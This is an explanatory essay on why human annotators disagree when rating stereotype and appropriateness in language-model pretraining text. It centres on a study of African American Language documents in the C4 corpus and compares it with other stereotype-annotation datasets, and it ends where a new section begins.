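# Human ratings of stereotype and appropriateness in language-model pretraining text, and why annotators disagree

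## The rating task and the study of African American Language in C4

To audit a pretraining corpus, the very large text collection from which a language model first learns to predict words, researchers ask people to rate a few hundred of its documents. Raters judge whether each document, usually a web page, gives a stereotypical or harmful picture of some group, and whether it would ever be appropriate for a language model to produce it. Researchers use these ratings to estimate how much of the corpus is harmful. However, two people who read the same page often rate it differently.

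The clearest case so far is *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), in which three native speakers of African American Language with expert training rated about a thousand documents from C4, a web corpus. The study deliberately gave them few definitions. Their answers to the two questions hardly matched.

### How people audit a pretraining corpus

Nobody reads a whole pretraining corpus. Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in regular snapshots, and process the pages automatically. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) lists the usual steps as source selection, language identification, quality filtering, safety or block-list filtering, and deduplication. An auditor examines the text that remains and, if someone has kept a copy, the text that was removed.

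Researchers usually audit pretraining text because they suspect that it causes a model's faults. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried to trace one such fault to C4. They put 294,000 questions about pairs of ethnic groups to UnifiedQA, a question-answering system built on a model trained on C4. The system leaned towards positive answers for "Jewish" and negative ones for "Arab". In C4 itself, 73.2% of the sentiment-bearing words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The two results are consistent, but the team noted that it had not shown a causal link. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar inference about African American speech. It reports that models keep implicit associations between African Americans and stereotypes about their upbringing,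 and gives stereotyped training text as the likely cause. An audit can establish whether the training text contains such stereotypes, but it cannot prove that they caused the model's associations.

Auditors have three main tools: word lists, classifiers and human readers. The simplest is a word list, which a program uses to flag or delete every document that contains a listed word. This takes very little computation and gives the same result every time, but it ignores context, so it can treat a sex-education page and a pornographic one the same way. A classifier is a statistical model that learns from labelled examples and scores each document. It can weigh many words together, but it also picks up the habits of the people who labelled its examples. Human readers can recognise a song lyric, a parody or a reclaimed slur, but they are slow, and their judgments depend partly on who they are.

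In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited 26.5 million Slovak web documents. They used an AI agent to look for defects and write simple rules over data already attached to each document. The rules ran through the whole corpus in 0.7 seconds, whereas classifying every document with a language model would have cost roughly $12,000 to $90,000 per pass. Although the audit was heavily automated, a person decided what counted as a defect. A native speaker labelled 255 documents without knowing which rule had picked them out, and the labels supported six of the agent's seven findings. The seventh was a supposed farm of machine-translated pages, in which the speaker found almost nothing wrong.

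People also disagree with the output of automatic filters. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two word lists and two classifiers over Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. One of the lists had been used to build C4. Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. The team deliberately picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so this figure is not the filters' error rate on the web at large. The finding fits an earlier result from *What Are They Filtering Out?*, in which Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they describe. The filters reduced harmful content but also reduced the representation of groups vulnerable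 to discrimination.

### C4, its block list and two varieties of English

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a filtered copy of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. It supplied training text for T5 and the Switch Transformer, two of the largest English language models of their time. Its makers kept pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English. They dropped lines with fewer than three words or without closing punctuation, and documents with fewer than five sentences. They also deleted every document containing any word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words", which was originally created to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions.

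Dodge and colleagues produced some of the first documentation of C4, and they host versions of it that isolate the effect of the block list, the last filtering step. C4.EN.NOBLOCKLIST, which passed every other filter, holds 395 million documents, and C4.EN, which also passed the block list, holds 365 million. The list removed about 8% of the documents but about a fifth of the text, since long documents have more chances to contain a banned word. Much of what it removed was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual, and other clusters dealt with science, medicine, law and politics.

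The deletions also fell unevenly across varieties of English. African American Language (AAL) refers to the rule-governed varieties of English that many, but not all, African Americans use, as do some other people. In AAL, the bare *be* in "he be driving" marks a habitual action. Speakers can also leave out *is*, as in "he at home", or use more than one negative in a clause, as in the lyric "none of my cars ain't rented". White Mainstream English (WME) is the variety associated with White Americans, which schools and news organisations often treat as the standard. AAL is also called African American English or African American Vernacular English, though the term AAL is becoming more common, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026). Deas and colleagues chose the terms AAL and WME to keep the connection between race and language visible.

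To find out whose English the block list removed, Dodge and colleagues used a classifier that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor had published in 2016, trained on 60 million geolocated tweets combined with US census data on race and ethnicity. The classifier estimates the probability that a document is in African American, Hispanic-aligned, White-aligned or other English. Classifying each document by its most likely label, Dodge and colleagues found that the block list removed 42% of the African American English documents and 6.2% of the White-aligned ones. Of the documents that remained, 97.8% were White-aligned and 0.07% were African American English. They recommended that builders of web corpora stop using block lists.

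Their audit measured how much AAL was left in C4, but it did not examine what the surviving documents were like, such as whether AAL speakers had written them or whether they mocked people who talk that way. A classifier trained on tweets cannot answer these questions, so Deas and colleagues brought in human readers.

### From 365 million documents to a rated sample

The study appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics that July. It covers 12 open pretraining corpora, in which documents classified as AAL make up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the total. For comparison, Deas and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of African Americans speak AAL, or roughly a tenth of the US population, though people who speak AAL at home may write much of what they post in something closer to WME. The study also tests 16 automated filters,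 most of which are more likely to discard AAL than WME. The human ratings cover only C4.

The selection began with the classifier that Dodge and colleagues had used. A document went into the AAL subset if AAL was its most likely label. This gave 280,604 documents in C4.EN and 447,032 in C4.EN.NOBLOCKLIST. By these counts, the block list removed about 37% of AAL documents, close to the earlier figure of 42%.

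Deas and colleagues drew the sample for rating from this subset. They took more texts from the upper probability bands because earlier research had often counted a document as AAL only when the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.8. They took three quarters of the sample from C4.EN because developers do not train on the version without the block list. The table shows the planned sample and the number of C4 documents in each band, along with the share of rated texts in which the annotators found any AAL.

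| Classifier's probability of AAL | C4 documents in the band | Planned share of the sample | Texts judged to contain AAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 10% | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 15% | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 30% | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 35% | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 10% | 23.0% |

The last column shows that native speakers agreed with the classifier less often, rather than more often, as its confidence rose. The annotators found AAL in fewer than half of the texts in every band. Deas and colleagues suggest that the classifier, which works from individual words, reacts to text that only resembles AAL vocabulary, such as abbreviations in search terms or the names of artists like Lil Wayne. Their examples from other corpora support this. A list of popular rappers scored 0.80, and so did a file that consisted largely of hash signs. The C4 sample also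 included a passage in Hawaiian Creole, apparently from a Bible translation.

The bands start at a score of 0.5, but a document could enter the AAL subset with a lower score if no other label scored higher. The five bands hold about 60,000 documents, compared with 280,604 in the C4.EN subset, so the human ratings don't cover a large part of the documents that the classifier labeled AAL. Deas and colleagues weighted each band by its size in the corpus to correct for the uneven sampling. The lowest band supplied a tenth of the sample but holds about 70% of the documents in the five bands, so it has the most influence on the published percentages.

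### The annotators and their five questions

The three annotators all identified themselves as native AAL speakers and had studied or worked in linguistics or language processing. They earned $22.50 an hour. Deas and colleagues wanted people who could spot the grammatical features of AAL and think about how a text might affect a language model, but acknowledge that such a group may not represent the wider AAL-speaking community.

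Three annotators each received 420 texts, including 50 that were given to all three. Two finished, and the third completed 299. The study reports judgements on 1,054 texts, which matches these numbers if the third annotator rated 35 of the shared texts.

For each text the annotators answered up to five questions, each on a four-point scale scored from 0 to 3. They came in this order:

1. *Human-likeness*: leaving dialect aside, did a person write this, or a machine?
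2. *Linguistic match*: does any part of the text show features or terms typical of AAL?
3. *Native speaker*: does it seem that an AAL speaker wrote the text, given how natural the AAL sounds?
4. *Stereotype*: does the text represent AAL or its speakers in a stereotypical or harmful way?
5. *Appropriateness*: would it ever be appropriate for a language model to generate this text?

Only annotators who answered the second question by saying that some or all of the text reflected AAL went on to the last three questions. Those who found no AAL instead had to say whether the text was in WME, another variety of English or something else. If the shares in the table held across the planned sample, about a third of the texts, or some 360 of the 1,054, reached the last three questions. Each annotator's own answer determined which questions came next, so one annotator might see AAL in a shared text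 and rate it for stereotype while another never reached that question.

*Data Caricatures* is inconsistent about which texts annotators rated on the last three dimensions. The main text says they rated those they judged both to contain AAL and to be *human-written*, but the annotators' instructions mention only the AAL condition. The results favour the instructions. Among C4.EN texts with AAL features, annotators judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker, and thought 70% of those were machine-written. They could hardly have answered the native-speaker question about such texts if they had been shown it only for texts they judged human-written. Deas and colleagues may still have excluded the machine-like texts when calculating the rates for stereotype and appropriateness. This matters because, by these figures, more than a third of the AAL texts looked machine-written to the annotators.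 The example item pictured in the study, an advertisement for a hip hop instrumental in the garbled, repetitive prose of pages written for search engines, gives an idea of such texts.

The annotators could also mark a text as uninterpretable, leave comments, and skip anything they were uncomfortable reading. Letting them skip texts is ordinary good practice with such material, but it could have reduced the responses to the texts most likely to get bad ratings.

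### The wording, and the decision to leave terms undefined

The instruction sheet contains a few sentences describing AAL and WME, followed by an instruction to rate each dimension "using your personal understanding of each". Some questions come with more guidance than others. For linguistic match, the guidance is close to a rule. Annotators should choose one of the two upper ratings if any portion of the text has features that could be associated with AAL, whether or not they sound natural.

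The stereotype question gives annotators less guidance. It asks whether the text "does or could" reflect "any stereotypical or harmful representations of AAL or its speakers", and its only hint is to consider whether the AAL "appears exaggerated or used mockingly". The wording is broad. "Could" includes texts that might seem stereotypical to some reader even if they don't to the annotator. "Or harmful" adds texts that do damage without relying on a stereotype, whether to the language or to its speakers. The hint covers parody but doesn't help annotators rate a sincere rap lyric full of guns and money.

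For appropriateness, the annotators were given only the question, which was whether they felt it would "ever be appropriate for a language model to generate the given text" as a reply to a user. An annotator who takes "ever" literally will reject almost nothing, since a user might ask for the lyrics of a violent song or for an example of a racist joke to analyse, while one who pictures an ordinary chatbot conversation will reject many texts. Deas and colleagues also treat a text that is appropriate to generate as appropriate to include in pretraining data, which the annotators were not asked to judge.

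Deas and colleagues explain that they avoided detailed definitions because they wanted the annotators' own perspectives on the texts and their own interpretations of the two dimensions. They took the idea from sociolinguistic research on language attitudes, which studies how listeners react to a way of speaking, so telling listeners beforehand which reaction is correct would spoil the measurement.

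Asking the three AAL speakers for their own opinions makes sense when the question is how a community sees itself portrayed. Outsiders have often set the standard for what counts as proper or offensive in Black speech, and a detailed rulebook might have done the same. The drawback is that a rating of 2 from one annotator may not mean the same as a 2 from another. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes an audit in which annotators instead applied a shared standard. Two in-house experts independently labelled 491 web pages using a set taxonomy of harms, and wherever they disagreed, the team discussed the case and refined the guidelines. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 (a measure that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly).

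### What the annotators found

Annotators judged 28.9% of the AAL texts in C4.EN inappropriate for a language model to generate and 24.5% to reinforce stereotypes. Before block-list filtering, the rates were 48.1% and 40.7%. Deas and colleagues split the four-point scales in half to calculate agreement, and the percentages seem to use the same split. If so, an inappropriate text is one rated 0 or 1 for appropriateness, and a stereotypical text is one rated 2 or 3 for stereotype. The abstract gives both figures as "more than 25%", which slightly overstates the stereotype figure for C4.EN.

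The gap between the two versions of C4 means that the block list removed a disproportionate share of the texts that AAL speakers found objectionable, but Dodge and colleagues found that it also removed 42% of all African American English documents. Many of the low-rated texts that remain in C4.EN contain a banned word that is misspelled or has asterisks in place of letters, so a program looking for exact matches misses it.

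Three published examples show that the two ratings do not always agree. A fragment about hanging around with "the mob", with its swear words starred out, scored 0 for appropriateness and 2 for stereotype, so the annotator disliked it on both counts. A one-line remark with a misspelled obscenity scored 0 on both, so the annotator evidently thought that a model should not talk like that but saw no caricature in it. A music news item about a feud between the rappers Drake and Meek Mill got the top mark for appropriateness and a 1 for stereotype.

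Other findings in the study help explain where the poorly rated material comes from. About 12% of the AAL documents in C4.EN share a run of at least eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with published hip hop lyrics, as do nearly 15% in the version without the block list. Deas and colleagues regard these figures as minimums because their matching misses variant spellings and no collection of lyrics is complete. Hip hop is a central part of Black culture, but its lyrics are a performance, and few people talk to a chatbot that way. Annotators also doubted that some texts came from AAL speakers, including a corporate social-media post urging readers to "ball out by clicking the link below" and posts by forum users imitating the dialect. Companies and forum users who imitate AAL tend to exaggerate the features they borrow, and annotators were told to look for such exaggeration when answering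 the stereotype question.

Annotators may give a lyric, a marketing post and a page of search-engine filler the same low rating for quite different reasons, and a number from 0 to 3 does not record the reason. The annotators agreed well on whether a text contained AAL, but only slightly on appropriateness, and no more than expected by chance on stereotype.

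## What counts as a stereotype in a text

Researchers broadly agree that a stereotype is a simplified belief about what the members of a group are like. It is much harder to decide whether a web page contains one. The page may state the belief, describe one person who fits it, or quote it to reject it. It may also make fun of how the group talks without claiming anything about the group. The question Deas and colleagues asked their annotators covers most of these cases at once, so two annotators could understand a page the same way and still rate it differently.

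### A belief about a group

Walter Lippmann called stereotypes "pictures in our heads" in 1922. Social psychologists later described them as mental structures that hold a person's knowledge, beliefs and expectations about a group. *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) connects this tradition with research on language and defines stereotypes as recurrent, socially constructed associations that attribute fixed characteristics to people because of their group. It distinguishes stereotypes from prejudice, which is a feeling about a group, and from discrimination, which is an action that disadvantages it. For example, a manager may believe that older people struggle with technology without disliking them or refusing to hire them.

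A stereotype can be flattering. The psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues sort stereotypes by how warm and how competent they make a group seem. Older people, for example, are often stereotyped as warm but not competent. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2021), a collection of about 17,000 test items for language models, defines a stereotype as an over-generalised belief about a particular group, such as the belief that Asians are good at maths. A sentiment classifier labelled 59% of the stereotypes written by the study's crowdworkers as positive, although it also counted neutral sentences as positive. By these definitions, a page that presents Black people as born athletes is stereotypical, but an annotator looking for harm may see nothing wrong with it.

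These definitions all describe what people believe, but an annotator has only a text, and lyrics and forum posts rarely state a belief about a whole group. Researchers therefore have to decide whether a description of one person can count as a stereotype. In *FairPrism*, a dataset of 5,000 texts generated by language models, Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues (2023) decided that it can. They define a text as stereotypical if it describes a group, or someone readers may assume belongs to that group, in a way that matches a widely held and overgeneralised view. They asked annotators to record separately whether the text generalised, because "Women are terrible at math" spreads the stereotype further than "Sally is terrible at math".

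In *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?*, a study of Reddit posts, Gunturi, Mun and colleagues (2026) counted a story about one person as stereotypical only if the writer presented that person as typical of the group. A post about one Black man who sells drugs could therefore be stereotypical under the FairPrism definition but not under theirs.

### Insults, toxicity and stereotypes that the writer rejects

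FairPrism's annotators rated stereotyping and demeaning content separately, each on a three-point scale. Demeaning content insults or disrespects a group or its members, or damages their reputation. Calling someone a slur demeans them without saying what their group is like. Stereotypes can also be compliments, such as praise for Asians' ability at maths. Gunturi and colleagues counted jokes and slurs that dehumanise a racial group as stereotypes even if they attribute no trait to it, so a slur rated only as demeaning in FairPrism could be a stereotype in their dataset.

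Toxicity, which developers use to mean rude, hateful or threatening language, is also different from stereotyping. Classifiers built to detect toxicity often miss stereotypes. When Fleisig and colleagues tested Detoxify, a popular classifier, it caught 52% of the texts that were only demeaning and 25% of those that were only stereotyping. A hate-speech classifier built on another model, ByT5, caught 46% and 64%, respectively. Gunturi and colleagues ran Google's toxicity scorer over posts that contained racial stereotypes, and 89.9% scored below the usual threshold. A block list of obscene words, like the one used for C4, is even less likely to find a stereotype in polite prose.

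Human readers can wrongly treat rough language as a sign of a stereotype. Fleisig and colleagues warn that their annotators may have equated explicit language, or particular varieties of a language, with harm even though the instructions told them not to. This is a serious risk with African American Language (AAL), since many of the poorly rated C4 texts contain disguised swear words.

A text can also mention a stereotype without endorsing it. FairPrism's example is the sentence "I don't get why people say women should stay in the kitchen." The writer repeats a stereotype about women but seems to object to it. A language model then replies that women are nurturing and that the kitchen is a domestic job, which endorses the stereotype. Fleisig and colleagues told annotators that a text that mentions a stereotype without implying agreement may not be stereotyping. They worried that a dataset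 that flagged every mention would silence the people stereotypes hurt, who have to name a stereotype to argue against it.

Gunturi and colleagues instructed Claude, the language model that labelled their posts, to count a stereotype only if the post endorsed it, not if the post reported, quoted or refuted someone else's. They also studied replies that told a story to challenge a stereotype, and the toxicity scorer flagged 9.4% of these. Such replies can repeat an insult in order to answer it, as when a daughter recalls that people called her family "lazy immigrants" while her mother cleaned offices.

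Deas and colleagues asked whether a text "reflects" a stereotypical representation, a word that covers texts that quote a stereotype as well as texts that assert it. There is some reason to count both, because a language model trains on the words of the stereotype whether or not the writer agrees with them. An annotator who thinks about the writer's intention could therefore rate a quotation differently from one who thinks about the model's training.

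Judging endorsement also requires context, which a web corpus often lacks. Gunturi and colleagues found that their annotators could not label replies accurately without seeing the post being answered. Many C4 texts are fragments, so if a forum reply quotes a racist remark and the earlier posts are missing, a reader may not be able to tell who is speaking. Lyrics are difficult even when complete, because a rapper may be boasting, playing a character or describing a neighbourhood, and listeners disagree about which.

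### Making fun of how people talk

A writer can caricature AAL without making any claim about the people who speak it. Linguists call parodies of this kind mock Ebonics, after an older name for AAL. The writer piles up misspellings and stock phrases, often with little regard for AAL's grammar, and leaves readers to infer that people who talk this way are foolish or uneducated. Deas and colleagues cite a 1999 article by Maggie Ronkin and Helen Karn on internet parodies of Ebonics as a source on this derogatory use of AAL.

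Companies borrow from AAL for a different reason, to market themselves, and Deas and colleagues cite 2020 work on this by Jennifer Roth-Gordon, Jessica Harris and Stephanie Zamora. The company behind the "ball out" post presumably wanted to sound fashionable and meant no insult, but Deas and colleagues argue that such posts add to misunderstandings of native speakers. An annotator who looks for mockery would find no problem with the advertisement, while one who looks for exaggeration might give it a high stereotype rating.

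Caricature of a language and stereotypes about its speakers often appear separately. A native speaker may write natural AAL about a life of crime, which fits a stereotype about Black people but does not distort their speech. A newspaper column in formal English, with no AAL, may claim that Black neighbourhoods are dangerous. Annotators in the C4 study never rated texts like this column for stereotype, because they reached that question only if they had found some AAL. The study's figure of 24.5% therefore leaves out stereotypes about Black people in mainstream English texts, which make up most of C4.

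Gunturi and colleagues include mockery of AAL in their list of 20 stereotypes about Black people, alongside crime, music and absent fathers. That makes sense for a study that only needs to find racist posts. An audit of how a corpus represents AAL has more reason to separate mockery of AAL from the other stereotypes, because the remedies differ. A developer could replace fake AAL with recordings of real conversation, but that would do nothing about essays that call Black people criminals.

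### Taking the C4 question apart

The stereotype question in the C4 study joins three pairs of alternatives: "does or could", "stereotypical or harmful" and "AAL or its speakers". Taking one from each pair gives eight questions, such as whether the text stereotypes AAL speakers and whether it could harm AAL. Because "or" joins the alternatives, a yes to any of the eight should strictly count as a yes to the whole question. Few annotators would work through all eight, though. Each is more likely to choose the version that seems most important, and the instructions do little to ensure that three annotators choose the same one.

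The three annotators agreed well about whether a native speaker wrote a text, but only at chance level about stereotypes. If all three had relied on the one hint in the instructions, about exaggerated or mocking AAL, they should have agreed about equally well on both questions, since both would depend on whether the AAL sounds natural. The gap suggests that at least one annotator was thinking about something other than caricature. The comparison is rough, because it rests on few shared texts and AAL can sound unnatural without being mocking, as in machine-written advertisements.

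The table shows how much the choice of reading matters. It gives a plausible answer for each of the study's three published examples under five readings of the question. The music post is the fragment about "the mob", and the drowning question is the one-line remark about whether an unnamed man is going to drown.

| Reading of the question | Music post (rated 2) | Drowning question (rated 0) | Drake news item (rated 1) |
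|---|---|---|---|
| Does it claim that AAL speakers share a trait? | No | No | No |
| Does it fit a familiar stereotype of Black people? | Yes, if "mob" suggests a gang | Only if the reader thinks of swimming | Somewhat, as a feud between rappers |
| Does it exaggerate or mock AAL? | Perhaps, in the spelling | No | No |
| Does it demean AAL or its speakers? | No | No | No |
| Could some reader find it stereotypical? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

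An annotator who required an actual claim about AAL speakers would give all three texts a 0, while one who took "could" seriously might give all three a 2 or 3. Only the second reading ranks the texts as the published ratings do, and it depends heavily on what the reader already knows. The music post later makes clear that the mob has something to do with music, so a rap fan may read the post as another fan's enthusiasm, while someone else reads it as a boast about organised crime. A reader who has in mind the common stereotype that Black Americans cannot swim, and who assumes that the man in the drowning question is Black, could find that stereotype in the question, though the annotator evidently did not.

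The Drake item describes a real quarrel between two named people. It might count as a stereotype under the FairPrism definition if a reader thinks feuding rappers match a widely held view of Black men. Gunturi and colleagues would not count it, because it does not present the two men as typical of any group. The writer also drops the *-s* from "he freestyle", as AAL speakers often do. An annotator could read this as natural AAL, an imitation or a typing error, and only an imitation would raise the question of caricature.

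How annotators interpret "stereotype" also affects the published percentages. If the study counts ratings of 2 and 3 as stereotypical, only the music post qualifies among the three. An annotator who required a claim about the group would not have given it a 2 or 3.

### How annotators fared in other projects

People can agree about stereotypes when the sentences are explicit. Nadeem and colleagues asked American crowdworkers to write a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a meaningless association for each of 321 terms, such as "Mexican" or "librarian". Five other workers then classified each association. The team kept an item if at least three of the five agreed, and 83% of the items passed. For stereotypes about African Americans, agreement averaged 0.83, where 1 means every worker gave the same answer. But the crowdworkers had written these sentences specifically to express a stereotype,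 and few web pages are that clear.

The same project also asked workers for neutral sentences, but they found these hard to write, and those who checked the sentences often classified them as stereotypes or anti-stereotypes. One supposedly neutral sentence described an Ethiopian woman who "had never been so angry", which matches the stereotype of the angry Black woman. Another described a chess player with a beard, and the team suspected that even this was not neutral, because people tend to think of both chess players and bearded men as wise. Nadeem and colleagues eventually dropped the neutral category. They suggest that stereotypes come to mind so easily that they influence people who are trying to avoid them. Readers who look for stereotypes may have the same problem, and the word "could" in the C4 question encourages them to look.

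FairPrism gave detailed instructions to 206 crowdworkers, three of whom judged each example. The crowdworkers roughly matched the US population on several characteristics, though Hispanic people were underrepresented. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average stereotyping score was 1.09 for the human-written prompts and 0.77 for the models' responses. Fleisig and colleagues published all 15,000 individual sets of answers instead of an agreement score so that users of the dataset could see where people disagreed. They suggest flagging a text if at least one of its three annotators found stereotyping or demeaning content, or if two did when the aim is to catch severe cases. The share of texts that count as harmful depends on which threshold is used.

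Gunturi and colleagues report the highest agreement among the studies of naturally occurring posts. Three people independently judged whether each of 50 Reddit posts expressed a racial stereotype, with 86% agreement and a kappa of 0.73. (Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement.) They worked in several rounds and used their disagreements to refine the codebook. The paper gives only the final figure, so it is unclear how much the revisions helped. It is also unclear whether the later rounds used new posts. If the annotators re-rated posts they had already discussed, 0.73 overstates how well they would agree on new ones.

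Their task was also easier than the C4 one. The annotators, who included the paper's authors, had helped develop the rules they applied. The posts came from a search for words that name racial groups, so most were at least about race. In C4, the annotators often had to decide whether an isolated line of slang implied anything about Black people.

The dataset in *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) excludes posts that annotators disagreed about. It contains 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German for testing stereotypes in language models. Sun first filtered out quotations, replies that argue against a stereotype, and ambiguous cases. Three native speakers then labelled each of the remaining 26,020 posts as either "no stereotype" or one of six kinds of stereotype, positive or negative, about gender, race or religion. Sun kept the 17,258 posts that all three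 labelled as the same kind of stereotype, and selected the final 12,000 from those.

The share of posts that survived ranged from 47% in Spanish and 54% in English to 85% in French and 87% in German. Sun also dropped posts that all three annotators had found free of stereotypes, so these shares are not agreement rates. A post also failed if all three saw a gender stereotype but disagreed on whether it was positive or negative. Someone who uses the finished dataset sees only unanimous labels and cannot tell how many of the 8,762 rejected posts were contested. Keeping only unanimous posts is reasonable for a test of language models, which needs items with a clear answer, but it would be misleading in an audit, because the contested documents are still in the corpus and a model will train on them.

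Even people who agree that a text contains a stereotype may disagree about what the stereotype is. For *Subjectivity in Stereotypes Against Migrants in Italian*, Lo, Stranisci and colleagues started with 1,022 Italian tweets and headlines that an earlier project had labelled as stereotypical. Five language researchers, given very few guidelines, copied out the words that expressed a stereotype and wrote a short sentence explaining each one. Three of them then sorted the recurring explanations into ten categories of their own. One put "they are nomads" under "privileged", another under "different from us" and the third under "invader", a disagreement that a yes-or-no label would not have recorded.

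### Asking about one thing at a time

Researchers could keep the aims of the C4 study and replace its single stereotype question with four narrower ones:

1. Does the text suggest that AAL speakers, or Black people in general, share some trait? If so, which words suggest it, and what is the trait?
2. Does the writer endorse that idea, reject it or only report it, or is it impossible to tell?
3. Does the AAL in the text look exaggerated or mocking?
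4. Does the text insult or demean AAL or the people who speak it?

The word "could" would disappear, or move to a separate question about how other readers might take the text. Annotators could still decide for themselves what counts as exaggerated or demeaning, so the study would still collect personal perspectives, as intended. If two annotators disagreed about the music post, the researchers would at least know whether the disagreement was about its spelling or about the mob.

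The extra questions would add little to the wage bill. FairPrism's crowdworkers earned 40 cents per example for answering a long questionnaire, which is about a minute and a half of work at the project's rate of $15 an hour. If the new questions took that much longer for each of the roughly 360 C4 texts with AAL features, they would add about $200 in wages at $22.50 an hour.

If a quarter of those 360 texts reflect a stereotype in some sense, only a dozen or so of these 90 texts might be examples of mockery. A larger sample would probably include more, but it would also cost more. To measure agreement on each question, several people would also have to rate many of the same texts, whereas most texts in the C4 study had one annotator. The questions might also influence the answers, because an annotator who has to think about stereotypes four times for every text may start to find them in innocent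 sentences like the one about the bearded chess player.

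## What appropriateness means for a model's training text

An annotator can see no stereotype in a text and still think a language model should not write it, as happened with the one-line remark about drowning. The appropriateness rating is about whether a text suits the situation in which a model would produce it.

### Words, speakers and settings

"Sit down" is normal from a teacher to a class and rude from a waiter to a customer, though the grammar is the same. The anthropologist Dell Hymes made this kind of point against Noam Chomsky, who had defined a speaker's competence as knowledge of grammar. In work published in 1972, Hymes used the term *communicative competence* for the wider knowledge people need to talk to each other. It includes knowing whether a sentence is grammatically possible, whether a listener could process it, whether it suits the situation, and whether anyone actually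 talks that way. Even polite language can be wrong for the situation, since a formal apology between close friends can be as out of place as swearing in a job interview.

People who share a language differ in how much of this knowledge they have. In *Toward an ethnology of speaking*, Bauman and Sherzer (1974) describe a speech community as an "organization of diversity", whose members differ in their command of socially appropriate speech. The three annotators in the C4 study may therefore have had different ideas of what suits a given occasion.

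The C4 question gave annotators little context. The speaker is a language model, which belongs to no speech community, so a sentence that sounds natural from a cousin may sound like mimicry from software. The audience is "a user" of unknown age, race and purpose, and the question specifies no setting, so each annotator had to imagine these details.

### The objection that appropriateness favours White speech

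American teachers often tell pupils that AAL is a legitimate variety of English but that school calls for the standard one. In *Undoing Appropriateness*, Flores and Rosa (2015) object that this advice treats standard English as an objective set of forms, when much of what people call standard depends on who is talking. Everyone has an accent, for instance, but listeners notice only some groups' accents. A Black or Latino pupil may follow every rule of standard English and still sound deficient to such a listener. If so, teaching pupils to speak appropriately puts the burden on them without addressing the listener's prejudice.

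Flores and Rosa call this listener the "white listening subject". They mean a way of hearing that anyone can adopt, rather than a particular White person. Recruiting AAL speakers as annotators doesn't fully answer the objection, because an AAL speaker may have learned at school that AAL doesn't belong in serious settings, and may see a chatbot as a serious setting.

The main reply comes from supporters of the approach that Flores and Rosa criticise, which they associate with the educator Lisa Delpit, among others. Supporters want pupils to keep their home variety and add the standard one, so that they can switch between them. Pupils will meet prejudiced teachers and employers long before those prejudices change, and knowing standard English may help in the meantime. Flores and Rosa expressly set aside whether individuals should adapt as a coping strategy, and ask instead whether teaching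 appropriateness reduces racial inequality. Both sides could be right, since advice that helps one pupil may do nothing to reduce that inequality. In a later essay, Rosa and Flores argue that affirming linguistic diversity has to go together with demands to change social structures.

A second reply is that some texts are inappropriate for reasons unrelated to dialect. An obscene insult translated into White Mainstream English (WME) is still unsuitable for a homework helper. This is true, but the C4 ratings can't show how often it applies, because the annotators rated no WME texts for appropriateness. Researchers could test the objection by writing each text in both varieties with the same content and giving the two versions to different annotators. If the AAL version scored lower, the variety itself would be lowering its score.

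The objection is harder to test if it always attributes an AAL speaker's low rating to internalised prejudice, because then no rating could count against it. It is more useful as a reason to ask annotators why they rejected a text.

### Four questions in one rating

An annotator could take the appropriateness question in at least four ways:

1. Is the text polite?
2. Should a model produce it for this user, in this conversation?
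3. Should a model ever produce it, for anyone?
4. Does it belong in a model's training data?

The wording matches the third question, but Deas and colleagues draw a conclusion about the fourth. An annotator in a hurry may well answer the first, because they can judge politeness from the text alone. The second has no definite answer until someone describes the user.

The word "ever" should push ratings up, since a text then passes if it suits a single situation, however unusual. Suppose two annotators agree about which of 100 texts would suit which situations. One takes "ever" literally and accepts 98, while the other pictures an ordinary chat and accepts 70. They will give different answers on 28 texts only because they read the question differently.

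The published ratings suggest that at least some annotators did not take "ever" literally. The drowning remark scored 0, although a novelist might easily ask a model for a line of dialogue like it. The four-point scale may have encouraged a looser reading. "Would it ever be appropriate?" is a yes-or-no question, so an annotator who wants to use the middle scores has to give them a meaning, such as "rarely" or "I'm not sure".

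FairPrism, the dataset of model-generated texts about gender and sexuality, avoids much of this by naming specific uses for the text. Fleisig and colleagues asked annotators to tick every application for which seeing the text would make them significantly less likely to use the system. When the model was continuing a person's writing, the choices were messages, such as emails, and creative text, such as stories. When it was replying to someone, the choices were answering questions as an assistant, chatting casually and sending automatic replies. Annotators also saw the human input that prompted each text.

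The answers often depended on the application, which a single appropriateness score would not have shown. In 1,394 annotations, the text would have put the annotator off using the system for emails but not for creative writing, and in 750 it was the other way round. These two groups make up about 29% of the 7,500 annotations in the half of the dataset where models continued someone's writing, the only half that offered these two choices.

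FairPrism's question has limits too. It measures whether a customer would be put off, but a customer may be put off by something harmless or enjoy something cruel. It also isn't about training data. Still, a similar list would have been easy to write for the C4 texts, and could have included quoting the text on request, writing it as dialogue in a story, and using it unprompted in an ordinary answer.

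### Speaking AAL and not wanting it from a chatbot

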